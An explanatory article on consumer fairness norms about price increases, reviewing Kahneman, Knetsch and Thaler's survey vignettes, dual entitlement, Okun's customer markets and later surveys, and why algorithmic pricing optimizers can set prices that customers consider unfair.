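# Consumer fairness norms about price increases as unwritten limits on pricing

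## Why a pricing optimizer can break a rule that no law states

Consumer fairness norms about price increases are shared judgments about which price rises a seller may make, whether or not any law backs them. In the best-known study of these norms, *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler surveyed people in two Canadian cities by telephone. Most accepted a rise that covered a seller's higher costs but objected to one that took advantage of higher demand. A seller who ignores such norms often breaks no law, yet may anger the public, lose customers and, in time, prompt new legislation.

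The norms matter more now that software sets or recommends so many prices. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026) cites a consultancy's survey of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries, 28 percent of whom used AI software for "real-time price optimization". A pricing optimizer is software that picks prices to maximize a stated objective, usually revenue or profit, based on estimates of how demand responds to price. It can work as intended and still choose a price that most customers would call unfair.

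### How a pricing optimizer arrives at a price

A pricing optimizer usually works in two phases, which *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (Inokuma, Ikeda and Takano, 2025) describes formally. It first fits a demand model to past prices and sales. It then searches for the prices with the highest predicted revenue or profit, usually between a lower and an upper bound for each item.

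An invented example shows the arithmetic. A shop pays $6 for a desk fan, and its past sales suggest that at a price of p dollars it will sell 200 − 10p fans a week. Predicted weekly profit is the margin on each fan times the number sold, or (p − 6)(200 − 10p). Now suppose a heat wave adds 60 fans a week to demand at every price. Or suppose demand stays put and the wholesale cost doubles to $12. The optimizer computes predicted profit at each candidate price:

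| Price | Ordinary week | Heat wave | Wholesale cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $400 | $640 | −$200 |
| $13 | $490 | $910 | $70 |
| $16 | $400 | $1,000 | $160 |
| $19 | $130 | $910 | $70 |

The best price is $13 in an ordinary week and $16 in either of the others. In general, if the shop sells a − bp fans at price p and each costs it c, the best price is a/(2b) + c/2. Stronger demand raises the first term and higher cost raises the second, so either can produce the same price increase. Most customers would accept $16 when the shop's own costs had doubled but resent it in the heat wave. The optimizer's output is the same in both cases because it contains only the price, while customers object to the reason for the price. An upper bound of $15 would not help much, because it would block the $16 price in both cases.

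The optimizer raises the price in the heat wave because price elasticity, the percentage fall in sales when the price rises by one percent, is lower. At $13, elasticity is about 1.9 in an ordinary week and 1.0 in the hot one. Customers who badly need a fan will accept a higher price, so the predicted gain from charging them more is larger.

Working systems follow the same steps with better statistics. Liu and Sustik (2021), in *Elasticity Based Demand Forecasting and Price Optimization for Online Retail*, described an early system at Walmart Labs that predicted demand and revenue at each of a set of retail prices and chose among them over a fixed period. *PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (Llenas, Salazar-Treviño and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in much more detail. PepsiCo's tool for everyday prices, PricingAI, runs in the United States and Mexico.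 It estimates how each product's sales respond to its own price and to the prices of other PepsiCo and competing products, across more than 40 product groups. It uses those elasticities to predict volume, combines volume with margins, and searches for the set of prices that best serves revenue, profit or a mixture of the two chosen by the user.

Users also set rules that the optimizer's prices must satisfy. Llenas and colleagues list price ladders, which keep the prices of different pack sizes in a sensible order, and limits on revenue, margin, profit, market share and units sold. None of these rules covers the reason for a price increase. A planner can still change individual prices by hand and see the predicted effect on the whole portfolio, and so can take into account what customers will tolerate. This safeguard is missing when an optimizer posts its own prices.

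### Dynamic and personalized pricing

Dynamic pricing means changing a price over time as demand, supply or competitors' prices change. "Surge pricing" is dynamic pricing that raises the price at peak demand, as when Uber raises fares at rush hour. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2025) treats "surge" pricing as another name for dynamic pricing in general, though it concedes that the term has no commonly agreed definition. The distinction is useful because dynamic prices also fall. Durbin and D'Innocenzio cite a web data company that tracked prices for electronics, clothing and home improvement goods in 2025 and found that about half of the US changes were decreases.

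Personalized pricing means showing customers different prices based on data about them. Critics call it "surveillance pricing". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, defines it more narrowly as the use of personal data to set prices according to what a company believes an individual is willing to spend. Shoppers can also see different prices when neither definition applies. In 2025 an investigation by Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found that the delivery service Instacart was showing shoppers different prices for identical products at the same stores. Instacart described these as tests that assigned shoppers to groups at random, and then ended them. Random assignment uses no personal data, but a shopper who discovers the price difference cannot tell whether personal data was used.

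A pricing optimizer can break a fairness norm without changing prices often or charging customers different prices. PepsiCo typically revises its everyday prices once or twice a year, and even a price that changes that rarely and is the same for everyone can rise for a reason that customers reject.

### Law, company rules and what customers accept

A seller who wants to charge $16 in the heat wave has to consider the law, the company's own written rules and its customers. Lawyers can list the legal limits, which are growing quickly in the United States. Maryland, New Jersey and Connecticut have recently restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set what they pay, and legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026. After California prosecutors alleged that Target's app showed higher prices once shoppers were inside a store, the company agreed to pay $5 million and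 to stop using geofencing, which detects where a phone is, to increase prices. Target denied personalizing prices. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in August 2026 that the agency has no authority to ban personalized pricing in all circumstances. On October 28 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to supply information for a study of the practice.

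Company rules are easier for software to apply because someone has already chosen them and written them down. PepsiCo keeps its price ladders and margin bounds in a configuration file that business users can edit without a programmer. Some companies also announce a rule publicly. Walmart's chief executive, John Furner, wrote in September 2026 that the chain does not use its digital shelf labels to raise prices based on the weather, the time of day or the shopper.

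Customers hold fairness norms without any such text, and a company may discover one only by breaking it. These norms also influence the other limits. Furner's rule addresses a suspicion that shoppers already had. The *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) calls the practice a long-established norm in some markets and contrary to consumers' reasonable expectations in many others, which makes those expectations part of a legal argument. A price rise that is lawful this year may therefore be unlawful later, partly because of how people reacted to it.

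### Why the objective and the data leave the reaction out

An optimizer could comply with a fairness norm by accident. If a price that broke the norm reduced sales, and the demand model predicted the loss, the optimizer would reject that price as unprofitable. Several things can prevent this.

Delay is one reason a pricing optimizer can break a fairness norm. PricingAI's model estimates each week's sales mainly from that week's prices, promotions, distribution and season. If a customer pays $16 for a fan in July and buys the next one elsewhere a year later, the first purchase adds to July's recorded profit. The lost sale contributes to a weak week the following summer, when the price is ordinary, and the model will tend to attribute the weakness to the season or that week's price.

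The company may also lose sales of its other products. A customer who decides that it is price gouging on cola may stop buying its crisps too, whatever their relative price. Cross-price elasticities don't capture this response because they describe substitution, such as some buyers switching to a cheaper cola when one brand raises its price.

Some of the anger comes from people who never saw the price. Durbin and D'Innocenzio report that social media posts have falsely implied that Walmart's new shelf labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices. Coca-Cola in 1999 and Wendy's in 2024 both provoked an outcry over price rises that no customer had yet paid. Because sales records contain only prices that a company charged, they cannot show how the public would respond to a plan, let alone a rumor.

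A seller that has never broken a fairness norm has no record of what happens when it does. Even ordinary responses to price are hard to estimate when prices rarely change. Llenas and colleagues say this leaves severe data limitations, which their model eases by pooling information across similar products and, where available, surveys in which shoppers choose among products. But pooling can't show how customers react to a broken norm if no product in the pool has ever provoked that reaction.

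Forecast errors make this worse. An optimizer that compares many candidate prices tends to pick one whose predicted revenue happens to be too high, a tendency that Inokuma and colleagues call optimistic bias. Methods for correcting this bias check the forecast against other historical data, so if the customers' reaction is missing from all of the data, the corrected forecast will leave it out too.

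### Okun's customer markets

Long before pricing software, economists noticed that many sellers choose to charge less than demand would allow. Arthur Okun, an economist at the Brookings Institution, built a theory of inflation around this fact. He first set it out in *Inflation* (1975) and developed it more fully in his book *Prices and Quantities* (1981). He contrasted auction markets, where the price moves until supply equals demand, with "customer markets", where sellers post prices and depend on repeat customers.

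His example is a hotel. Finding out what other hotels offer takes time and trouble, so a guest who was satisfied last time and trusts the hotel to keep its terms has little reason to look. A price rise gives the guest a reason. In the short run most guests pay, because they have not yet looked elsewhere. Later they look, word spreads, and demand proves much more sensitive to price than it first seemed. A hotel that cares about future profit will therefore "underprice" for now, and will do so most when business is best.

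Charging $16 instead of $13 per fan in a single hot week earns the shop an extra $90. If the increase permanently reduces its ordinary sales by 2 percent, the shop loses $9.80 a week, which cancels the gain in a little over nine weeks. An optimizer that maximizes this week's profit counts the $90 but not the later losses.

Okun also explained why the reason for a price increase matters. Buyers and sellers who deal with each other repeatedly adopt conventions of fair play, which usually tie price to cost. He observed that a firm can tell its customers that higher costs forced it to raise prices, but not that strong demand now lets it take a larger share of the benefit from their relationship. In the 1981 book, which Kahneman and colleagues quote, he noted that popular events sell tickets at standard prices and that some new car models have waiting lists of several months. He attributed sellers'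 restraint to customers' hostility toward price increases that costs do not justify.

Okun's account was a sketch, which he admitted in 1975 had "no empirical flesh". Sticky prices can also be explained without fairness. *Price Setting in Forward-Looking Customer Markets*, by Nakamura and Steinsson, models consumers who form habits, which tempts a firm to promise low prices and then gouge the customers it has hooked. The firm does better by committing itself to a sticky price. Under both theories, maximizing a single week's profit is a mistake. The fairness account adds that customers care why a price rose, which surveys can test directly. In both cases, customers' long-run response is hard to measure, and Okun thought firms could estimate it only through expensive market research, if at all.

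### What "unfair" means here

In this subject, "unfair" describes what a population thinks. Kahneman and colleagues used "it is fair" as shorthand for "a substantial majority of the population studied thinks it fair", and "unfair" works the same way. 82 percent of their respondents objected to a hardware store raising the price of snow shovels after a storm, so the increase was unfair in this sense. A survey can check whether such a claim is true of a particular population at a particular time.

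The surveys do not settle whether the majority is right. Standard economic analysis treats a price rise in a shortage as ethically neutral. One can also argue that it is beneficial, because a higher price discourages hoarding and may draw in new supply, while holding the price down leaves the goods to whoever arrives first. But a higher price favors people with more money, who may not be the people most in need. Kahneman and colleagues stress that people judge a new price against an earlier one because the earlier one is normal, not necessarily because it was just. A pricing manager who thinks the public is wrong about shovels will still have to deal with its reaction.

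Before an optimizer can safely set prices on its own, the manager therefore has to learn which rules customers apply and where those rules stop, estimate what breaking them would cost, and predict how people will judge a price they have not yet seen. The manager then has to build these findings into the system and test it on a few customers before using it for all of them.

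## The rules people apply when they judge a price rise

Kahneman and colleagues worked out the rules from telephone surveys they ran in Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. Interviewers called randomly selected residents in the evening, equal numbers of men and women, and spoke to each for about ten minutes. They read out short invented cases in which a shop, a landlord or an employer changed a price, a rent or a wage, and the respondent said whether the change was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Each interview included at most five of these questions.

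The published percentages combine the two favorable answers as "acceptable" and the two unfavorable ones as "unfair". Between 94 and 195 people judged each vignette. With 100 respondents, sampling error can move a figure near 50 percent by about ten points either way, so 82 percent is a clear majority and 53 percent is close to a tie. When comparing two versions of a vignette, the researchers never asked the same person about both. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) explain in a companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, that people who hear both versions notice differences that would not have affected their judgment of either one alone.

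### The reference transaction and dual entitlement

People judge a new price against an earlier or usual deal, which Kahneman and colleagues call the reference transaction. They define it as a relevant precedent that includes the price the customer pays (the reference price) and a positive profit for the seller (the reference profit). They applied the idea only to cases where nobody disputes that the precedent was fair.

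People judge a price rise against a precedent, which can be a posted price, the market price or their own past dealings with the seller. For returning customers, the reference price is normally the last price they paid, unless the seller made clear that it was temporary. New customers compare the price with what competitors charge. Many respondents could therefore consider a rent increase fair for a new tenant but unfair for one renewing a lease. They judged wages in a similar way. When other photocopying shops began paying less, 83 percent thought it unfair for a shop to cut its current employee's pay, but 73 percent accepted the lower wage for a replacement.

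A price sometimes has more than one plausible precedent. If every other shop in town has already raised its price, a customer can compare the last shop's new price with its old one or with what competitors now charge. People objected less to an increase that wasn't caused by higher costs when competitors had raised their prices first. Two customers can therefore agree on the principle but disagree about a particular price.

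The main conclusion of the surveys is a principle that Kahneman and colleagues call dual entitlement. Customers are entitled to the reference price, and the seller is entitled to its reference profit. The seller may not increase its profit by arbitrarily denying customers the reference price. But if something threatens the reference profit, the seller may set a new price that protects it, even at the customers' expense. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of the work for which Thaler won that year's Nobel prize in economics, quotes his later explanation that buyers and sellers both feel entitled to the terms they are used to and treat any worsening of those terms as a loss.

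Suppose a shop used to charge p₀ for an item that cost it c₀, and now charges p₁ for one that costs it c₁. The customer's outcome is p₀ − p₁. The shop's outcome is (p₁ − c₁) − (p₀ − c₀), its new profit on a sale minus its old one. Under this principle, a price increase is unfair when the customer's outcome is negative and the shop's is positive, because the shop then gains by making the customer lose.

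In the snow shovel vignette, the price goes from $15 to $20 while the store's cost stays the same, so the customer loses $5 and the store gains $5. If the wholesale price had also gone up by $5, the customer would still have lost $5 but the store would have gained nothing.

The fairness norm is stricter than the profit calculation when demand rises and can be looser when costs rise. If the shop that sells desk fans for $13 charges $16 in a heat wave, it gains $3 a fan and each customer loses $3. If its wholesale cost instead doubles from $6 to $12, a $16 price leaves it with $4 a fan rather than the usual $7, and it could charge up to $19 without exceeding its reference profit. The most profitable price would still be $16, because too many customers would refuse to pay $19.

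### Raising a price because demand rose

The snow shovel price increase came after a blizzard, and 82 percent of 107 respondents called the increase unfair. People may have objected only because the store was profiting from an emergency.

The apple vignette suggests that people object to price rises even on goods they don't need. A town has run short of Red Delicious apples, but every store has plenty of other varieties. One grocer receives a shipment at the regular wholesale cost and charges 25 percent more than usual. Although shoppers could buy other apples instead, 63 percent of 102 respondents thought the increase unfair. A majority also objected when a popular restaurant added $5 to Saturday night reservations, though Kahneman and colleagues give no exact figure.

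The objection was weaker for apples than for shovels, by more than chance would explain. But the shovel price rises by a third and the apple price by a quarter, shovels are more urgent, and apples have substitutes, so nobody can tell from these two questions which difference softened the judgment. While 63 percent objected, a large minority of 37 percent saw nothing wrong.

A store that keeps its shovels at $15 when it could charge $20 gives up $5 on each one. Standard economic theory treats this opportunity cost like any other reduction in profit. Respondents did not, because the store still earned its usual profit on every shovel and they saw no loss for it to recover. This distinction between money forgone and money spent explains most of the difference between the public's rules and the goal of maximizing profit.

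Some sellers have acted as though they knew the rule. When gasoline ran short on the US West Coast in 1920, the dominant supplier, Standard Oil of California, rationed it and did not raise the price, though no government controlled prices or threatened to. Gasoline was more expensive in the East, where there was no shortage but oil companies had to pay more for crude. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, whose study Kahneman and colleagues cite, found from the company's confidential documents that its officers wanted to appear fair. The documents are evidence that managers gave up revenue for the reason Okun proposed, though one company's papers can't show how common this restraint was.

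### Passing on a higher cost

In one survey question, a transport mix-up causes a local shortage of lettuce, and the wholesale price rises. A grocer who paid 30 cents a head more than usual raises the price to customers by 30 cents a head. Of 101 respondents, 79 percent found this acceptable. Lettuce was scarce, as apples were in the earlier example, so a shortage alone does not make a price increase unfair.

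Most people accepted a price rise that covered higher costs even when it hurt someone vulnerable. In another vignette, a landlord's costs have risen substantially, and he raises the rent on a small house to cover them at lease renewal. The tenant lives on a fixed income and will have to move, though other small houses are available. Of 151 respondents, 75 percent accepted the increase. In the fuller breakdown in Kahneman and colleagues' companion paper, 39 percent called it completely fair and only 7 percent very unfair. Those who accepted it did not require the landlord to be charitable or to split the extra cost with the tenant, since dual entitlement lets a seller pass on all of it.

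People accept a price rise to cover a cost only if the cost belongs to the product being sold. Respondents thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to make up for losing another source of income. But 62 percent accepted higher rents in one of two otherwise identical buildings when that building had needed a more expensive foundation. The foundation counts as a cost of the apartments even though it gives the tenants nothing extra.

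In the peanut butter vignette, a grocer with several months' supply in the store hears that the wholesale price has gone up and immediately raises the price of the jars he already has. Of 147 respondents, 79 percent called this unfair. Kahneman and colleagues compare the respondents' reasoning to first-in, first-out accounting, in which a business assigns its oldest costs to the first units it sells. Most people look at what the grocer paid for the jars, while an economist would use the new wholesale price, because that is what he must pay to replace each one.

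A retailer that uses pricing software can easily do what the peanut butter grocer did. If it feeds the latest wholesale price into a pricing optimizer, the optimizer will then raise the price of stock that the retailer bought for less, even though the retailer can truthfully say that its costs have risen.

The lettuce grocer raises his price by exactly the 30-cent increase in his cost. A grocer with a constant percentage markup, who always charges twice the wholesale price, would add 60 cents and keep 30 of them as extra profit. Under dual entitlement, those 30 cents are a gain at the customer's expense. But in both the lettuce and the fixed-income tenant vignettes, the seller only covers the higher cost, so the results don't show whether customers would notice or mind the difference.

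### Keeping the savings when costs fall

Everything so far about rising costs also fits a simpler rule, that a fair price equals the seller's cost plus a normal profit. Kahneman and colleagues began with this hypothesis. Companies often set prices this way, and Okun had remarked that many suppliers present themselves to customers as brokers who take a set share of each sale.

The two rules differ when costs fall. Under a cost-plus rule, a seller whose costs drop by $20 must lower its price by $20. Under dual entitlement, the seller may leave its price unchanged and keep the extra profit, because a customer who still pays the reference price has lost nothing.

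To separate the rules, the researchers described a small factory that sells all the tables it can make at $200 each. Cheaper materials reduce the cost of making each table by $20, and the factory leaves its price alone. Of 100 respondents, 53 percent found this acceptable and 47 percent unfair. If people followed a cost-plus rule, they should have objected about as strongly as they did to the snow shovel price increase. Another group heard that costs had fallen by $40 and the factory had cut its price by $20. In that group, 79 percent found the factory's decision acceptable, although its profit again rose by $20 a table.

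An earlier survey, which the companion paper reports, was a more favorable test of the cost-plus hypothesis. It collected 975 responses in Toronto about a table that had been selling for $150 and now cost the seller $20 less. Interviewers asked whether fairness required a new price and, if so, what a fair one would be. Depending on the version, the seller was a furniture factory, a carpenter working alone, a wholesaler or a furniture store, and the saving came from cheaper supplies or a more efficient method. Kahneman and colleagues expected people to apply the cost-plus rule most strictly to middlemen, and to savings from cheaper supplies rather than from the seller's own ingenuity.

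The responses did not support either expectation well. Even for a store or wholesaler with cheaper supplies, only about a third of respondents named a fair price of $130 or less, and about half said the seller need not change its price. Sixty-three percent would have let the carpenter keep everything he saved on supplies, compared with 47 to 51 percent for the other sellers. The researchers attributed this difference to the small size of his business, since respondents did not show the same generosity to the factory, which also makes tables.

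The public was divided, however, over how much of a saving a seller could fairly keep, so these results do not show that keeping all of it is generally considered fair. When supplies became cheaper, the average fair price was between $141 and $144, depending on the seller, so respondents on average wanted customers to get $6 to $9 of the $20 saving. Some would have required the seller to pass on nothing, and others the full amount.

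It is also unclear how people would answer if they had the whole history of the price in mind. Each person in the Toronto survey judged both kinds of saving, one after the other. Two-thirds gave the same fair price for both, but most of the rest set a lower price when the saving came from cheaper supplies. This preference disappeared when the researchers compared only first answers, so that different people judged each kind of saving. They called a rule weak if people apply it only when they have a contrasting case in front of them, and they allowed that cost-plus might be a weak rule. In *Pricing under Fairness Concerns*, Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat (2019) note that later surveys confirmed the rules on higher demand and higher costs but found that people do expect a price cut when costs fall. In one of those surveys, the price of a rug had risen with its cost, and the cost had then come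 back down. Customers who have just paid more because a seller's costs rose may well remember that when the costs fall.

### Market power and the size of the increase

In one vignette, a grocery chain has stores in many towns and faces competition in most of them. It charges an average of 5 percent more in one town where it has no competition, although its costs and sales volume there are the same as elsewhere. Of 101 respondents, 76 percent called this unfair. People took the chain's prices in other towns as the reference and objected to the gap, even though no price had gone up over time.

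Respondents objected even more when the lack of competition was temporary. Nearly all condemned a store that raised its prices while its only competitor was forced to close for a time, and many said they would shop elsewhere.

Kahneman and colleagues also asked the grocery chain question with prices 10 and 15 percent higher, and the answers did not differ significantly from those for 5 percent. People were judging the chain's reason for charging more rather than the amount.

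This is probably the study's most inconvenient result for anyone running a pricing optimizer. The easiest safeguard to build is a limit on the size of price changes, but a 5 percent limit would have allowed a price difference that three-quarters of respondents rejected. Like the upper bound on the fan's price, it would also block some increases that customers accept.

The finding has limits too. If each version had about 100 respondents, the researchers could not reliably have detected a difference of less than about 12 percentage points. Each person saw only one version, so people might give size a little weight if they saw a small increase next to a large one. The share of people who call a price unfair is also a poor measure of how angry they are. A 15 percent increase might make the same people much angrier than a 5 percent one, which would affect what they did next. Still, the result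 rules out the idea that most people will overlook an unfair price difference because it is only a few percent.

### Charging one customer more

In the vignette that people disliked most, the tenant of a small house will soon need a new lease. Before setting the rent, the landlord finds out that the tenant's new job is just down the road, which makes a move improbable, so he asks for $40 a month more than he had intended. Of 157 respondents, 91 percent called this unfair.

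Two landlords each own a small house and raise the rent when the lease is renewed. The first does so to cover his costs, and his tenant, who is on a fixed income, has to leave. Only 25 percent of people thought this increase unfair. The second raises the rent because he has found out that his tenant, who has a new job, has little choice but to stay, and the tenant pays. More people thought this increase unfair, even though it did less harm, which suggests that they were judging the landlord's reason for the increase rather than its effect on the tenant.

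Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people find it exceptionally offensive when a seller deliberately exploits one individual's dependence, as when a landlord raises the rent because the tenant has taken a job nearby and is unlikely to move. Economists had usually given practical reasons why a monopolist does not charge each customer the most that he or she would pay. The seller doesn't know what that amount is, and customers who pay little can resell to those who would pay more. Public outrage is another obstacle, and it has become more important as data and software have made it easier to estimate what each customer would pay. A personalized pricing system may, for example, infer from someone's location or purchase history that they have few alternatives.

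The 91 percent figure may not hold for every personalized price. The vignette involves a person's home, an existing relationship, and a landlord who changes his mind because of something he learns about the tenant. A higher price for a hotel room that a stranger books online has few of these features. But no other vignette on prices or rents came as close to unanimous rejection.

### Auctions, and goods that people can resell

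An auction sells to the customer who will pay the most, so it lets the seller gain as much as possible from a shortage. In the mid-1980s, when Cabbage Patch dolls were hard to get, the researchers described a scenario in which a store has been sold out of them for a month. A week before Christmas, the store finds one more in a storeroom and announces over the loudspeakers that it will auction the doll. Of 101 respondents, 74 percent called this unfair.

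When the researchers added a sentence saying that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, the figure dropped to 21 percent. The winning bidder still pays just as much, and a family that can't afford to bid still goes without. The only change is that the store no longer gains. In terms of dual entitlement, the customer still loses but the seller now neither gains nor loses, as when a seller passes on a cost. The two situations have little else in common, and people accepted both, so this is some of the best evidence that they object to the seller's gain.

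In the companion paper, Kahneman and colleagues also asked 191 adults in the Vancouver area how a football team should distribute its remaining tickets for a game in great demand. Of these, 68 percent thought a queue was the fairest method, 28 percent chose a lottery and 4 percent chose an auction, which 75 percent considered the least fair. Economists would rank the methods in the opposite order, because an auction gives the tickets to those willing to pay most and a queue wastes everybody's time. Shaddy and Shah (2021), in *How to Distribute Scarce Goods and Services*, suggest that consumers may tolerate higher prices in a shortage if they understand that those prices can direct goods to the people who will make the best use of them.

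People do not object to every auction. They do not accuse a homeowner of gouging for taking the highest offer, and they admire someone who sells shares for twice what they cost a month ago. Kahneman and colleagues propose that a seller may charge whatever the market will bear for goods with an active resale market, especially goods held as a store of value. Someone who pays more for a painting because demand has risen has not lost anything, because they could resell it at about that price. Someone who pays more for an apple or a restaurant reservation is not compensated in this way.

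This is their reasoning about familiar examples, and they report no survey percentage for it. It fits the rest of the theory but is hard to reconcile with the response to ticket sales. An auction of football tickets was very unpopular, even though fans can often resell tickets, and those for popular games may fetch more than the printed price. Perhaps the exception depends less on whether resale is possible than on whether people usually buy the thing with resale in mind. Sellers of tickets or limited-edition shoes can't safely assume that the exception covers them.

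### Surcharges and lost discounts

The way a seller describes a price can change how people judge an increase of the same size. Two versions of a vignette describe a popular car in short supply, with a two-month wait for delivery. In one, a dealer who has been selling the car at list price now charges $200 above list. In the other, the dealer has been selling it at $200 below list and now charges list price.

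| | Old price | New price | Respondents | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharge | List price | $200 above list | 130 | 71% |
| Lost discount | $200 below list | List price | 123 | 42% |

Both dealers take advantage of a shortage by raising the price $200. A gap this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100,000 such surveys.

The explanation is the reference price. In the surcharge version it can only be the list price, so the customer has plainly lost $200. In the discount version people can choose either price as the reference. Those who choose the discounted price still see a loss, while those who choose the list price see the end of a bonus. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, connect this with loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They estimate that a loss has about twice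 the weight of an equal gain for small and moderate sums of money. They also use the distinction to explain why firms that charge credit card customers more always call the difference a cash discount rather than a card surcharge.

A temporary surcharge is especially hard to defend. If a permanent increase lasts long enough, customers may come to accept the new price as normal, which makes it their reference price, but a temporary surcharge ends too soon for that. A seller who withdraws a discount only returns to a price that customers have already seen. Kahneman and colleagues therefore predicted that sellers would tend to lower prices by offering discounts rather than by cutting the list price, and they noted that temporary discounts are much more common than temporary surcharges.

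Low prices can make later increases seem unfair. If a ski hotel offers very cheap rooms in the off-season, its guests may treat those rates as the reference. The Christmas rate then looks like gouging, even though the hotel could not cover its fixed costs if it charged off-season rates all year. A pricing optimizer that cuts prices sharply whenever demand is slack could cause the same problem. If the seller labels the low price as a temporary discount from a posted regular price, customers have a reason to keep the regular price as their reference.

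Framing a price rise as a lost discount doesn't satisfy everyone, since 42 percent of respondents still objected. It also works only if customers believe the list price is the real price. Someone who has paid the discounted price every week for two years has good reason to think that is the real price.

### The rules as if-then statements

The table puts all these results on one scale, the share of respondents who called the seller's action unfair.

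| If a seller... | then most people... | Vignette | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises a price because demand rose, with no rise in cost | object | Snow shovels after a storm, $15 to $20 | 82% |
| does so when close substitutes are plentiful | object | Scarce apples, 25% above the usual price | 63% |
| adds a charge at a busy time | object | $5 for a Saturday restaurant reservation | A majority |
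| raises a price by no more than its own cost rose | accept it | Lettuce, 30 cents a head | 21% |
| covers a higher cost although the customer suffers | accept it | Tenant on a fixed income | 25% |
| raises the price of stock it bought at the old cost | object | Peanut butter already in the store | 79% |
| keeps its price the same when its costs fall | are evenly divided | Tables that cost $20 less to make | 47% |
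| passes on half of a saving | accept it | Tables that cost $40 less, price cut by $20 | 21% |
| charges more where it has no competitor | object, whether the gap is 5, 10 or 15% | Grocery chain, 5% version | 76% |
| charges one customer more because that customer is unlikely to leave | object | Tenant with a new job nearby | 91% |
| auctions a scarce item and keeps the money | object | Last Cabbage Patch doll | 74% |
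| auctions it and gives the money to charity | accept it | The same doll, proceeds to UNICEF | 21% |
| adds a surcharge to the list price in a shortage | object | Car at $200 above list | 71% |
| withdraws a discount of the same size | accept it, narrowly | Car back at list price | 42% |
| charges the market price for a good with an active resale market | accept it | Houses, paintings and shares | No survey figure |

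## Where the rules hold, vary and change

These percentages come from two Canadian cities in the mid-1980s. Later surveys mostly confirm the findings on higher demand and higher costs but conflict with the finding on falling costs. People's idea of a fair price also changes with experience. In 2026, several US states turned one fairness norm into law.

### Surveys in other countries

Eyster and colleagues summarize the later surveys. In the largest, Frey and Pommerehne (1993) questioned 1,750 households in Switzerland and Germany and found that they too disliked price increases that raised the seller's markup, meaning the price divided by the cost of supplying one more unit. Shiller, Boycko and Korobov (1991) found the same among 391 people in Russia and 361 in the United States. The Russians had little experience of a market economy, because the Soviet Union still existed when the study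 was published, so the norm does not seem to depend on having grown up in one. In the Netherlands, Gielissen, Dutilh and Graafland (2008) surveyed 307 people, who thought price increases were fair when costs had risen but unfair when demand had risen.

Maxwell (1995) surveyed 72 students at a Florida university to test whether people object to demand-based price increases only in an emergency. When hardship had caused the extra demand, 86 percent called the price increase unfair, and 69 percent still did when demand had risen for ordinary reasons. With so few students, the 69 percent could be off by more than ten points, but most such students would probably object even without an emergency. A seller therefore can't assume that customers will accept higher prices on a busy Saturday.

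These surveys cover North America, Europe and Russia, so for a seller in India or Brazil the 1986 rules are a reasonable first guess that still needs testing. The most recent survey, the Dutch one, came out a year before Uber was founded, so none of these results can show whether ride-hailing has changed people's answers.

### When customers don't know the seller's costs

Support for the rule on higher costs is less consistent. In 1989 Urbany, Madden and Dickson asked 40 US consumers by telephone about a bank that introduced a 25-cent charge for using a cash machine. When higher costs justified the charge, 58 percent thought it fair, compared with 29 percent without that justification. The reason for the charge mattered, but 42 percent did not call even the justified charge fair, while only 21 percent had objected to the more expensive lettuce. The sample was too small to give a precise figure,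 and people may resent a new charge more than an increase in an existing one.

In a vignette, the researcher tells respondents what happened to the seller's costs, but real customers have to guess. In Eyster and colleagues' theory, a customer who sees a higher price infers that the seller's costs have risen, but underestimates by how much. The customer then attributes the rest of the price increase to a higher markup, which seems unfair.

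The fan shop normally pays $6 for a fan and charges $13, a markup of about 2.2. When its cost doubles to $12 and it charges $16, the markup falls to 1.3 and the shop earns $4 per fan instead of $7. But a customer who thinks the cost has risen only to $7 will believe that the markup has risen to 2.3 and that the shop is gouging.

As evidence for this kind of mistake, Eyster and colleagues cite a survey of 362 people in New Jersey by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997). Respondents imagined that all prices and incomes had risen by 25 percent in six months, and that an armchair they had planned to buy had gone up from $400 to $500. The chair was no more expensive in real terms, but 38 percent said they would be less likely to buy it and only 7 percent said more likely. The survey supports the theory only weakly, because while some respondents may have suspected a higher markup, others may have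 compared $500 with $400 and forgotten that their pay had risen too.

It is also unclear how people treat fixed costs, which a seller pays however much it sells. Eyster and colleagues found that nearly all the experiments concern the cost of one more unit. For fixed costs, they offer only anecdotes. People angry at Uber's surge pricing seldom mentioned that the company had never reported a profit, and people who complain about drug prices rarely bring up the cost of research. But in one vignette, most of the Canadians accepted higher rents to cover an expensive foundation, which is a fixed cost. Neither the anecdotes nor the vignette is a reliable guide for an airline or a software company, whose costs are mostly fixed.

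### Sharing a cost saving

The Canadian respondents were almost evenly divided over whether it was fair for a factory to keep all of a $20 saving. Two later surveys suggest that customers expect firms to pass on some of their savings.

Kalapurakal, Dickson and Urbany (1991) asked 189 US business students to judge a store's pricing after a cost increase was reversed. A department store buys a rug for $100 and sells it for $200. Exchange rates push the rug's cost up to $120, and the store raises the price to $220. The cost then falls back to $100. The students rated the store's options from −3 (extremely unfair) to +3 (extremely fair). Returning to $200 scored +2.3, while staying at $220 scored −0.4.

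The students preferred the price cut, but −0.4 is close to neutral, so they condemned the store only mildly for keeping the higher price. The wording may also have influenced them, because it described doubling the cost as standard practice, which encourages people to apply a cost-plus rule. And because the story begins with a $200 rug, some students may still have regarded $200 as the reference price. They would have seen the store as charging $20 extra after the reason for the increase had gone, which is also unfair under dual entitlement.

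Konow (2001) asked US respondents about a factory that sells a table for $150 and finds a supplier who charges $20 less for materials. Respondents put the new fair price at $138, which gives the customer $12 of the saving. In the Toronto survey, which asked about almost the same table, the customer's average share was between $6 and $9.

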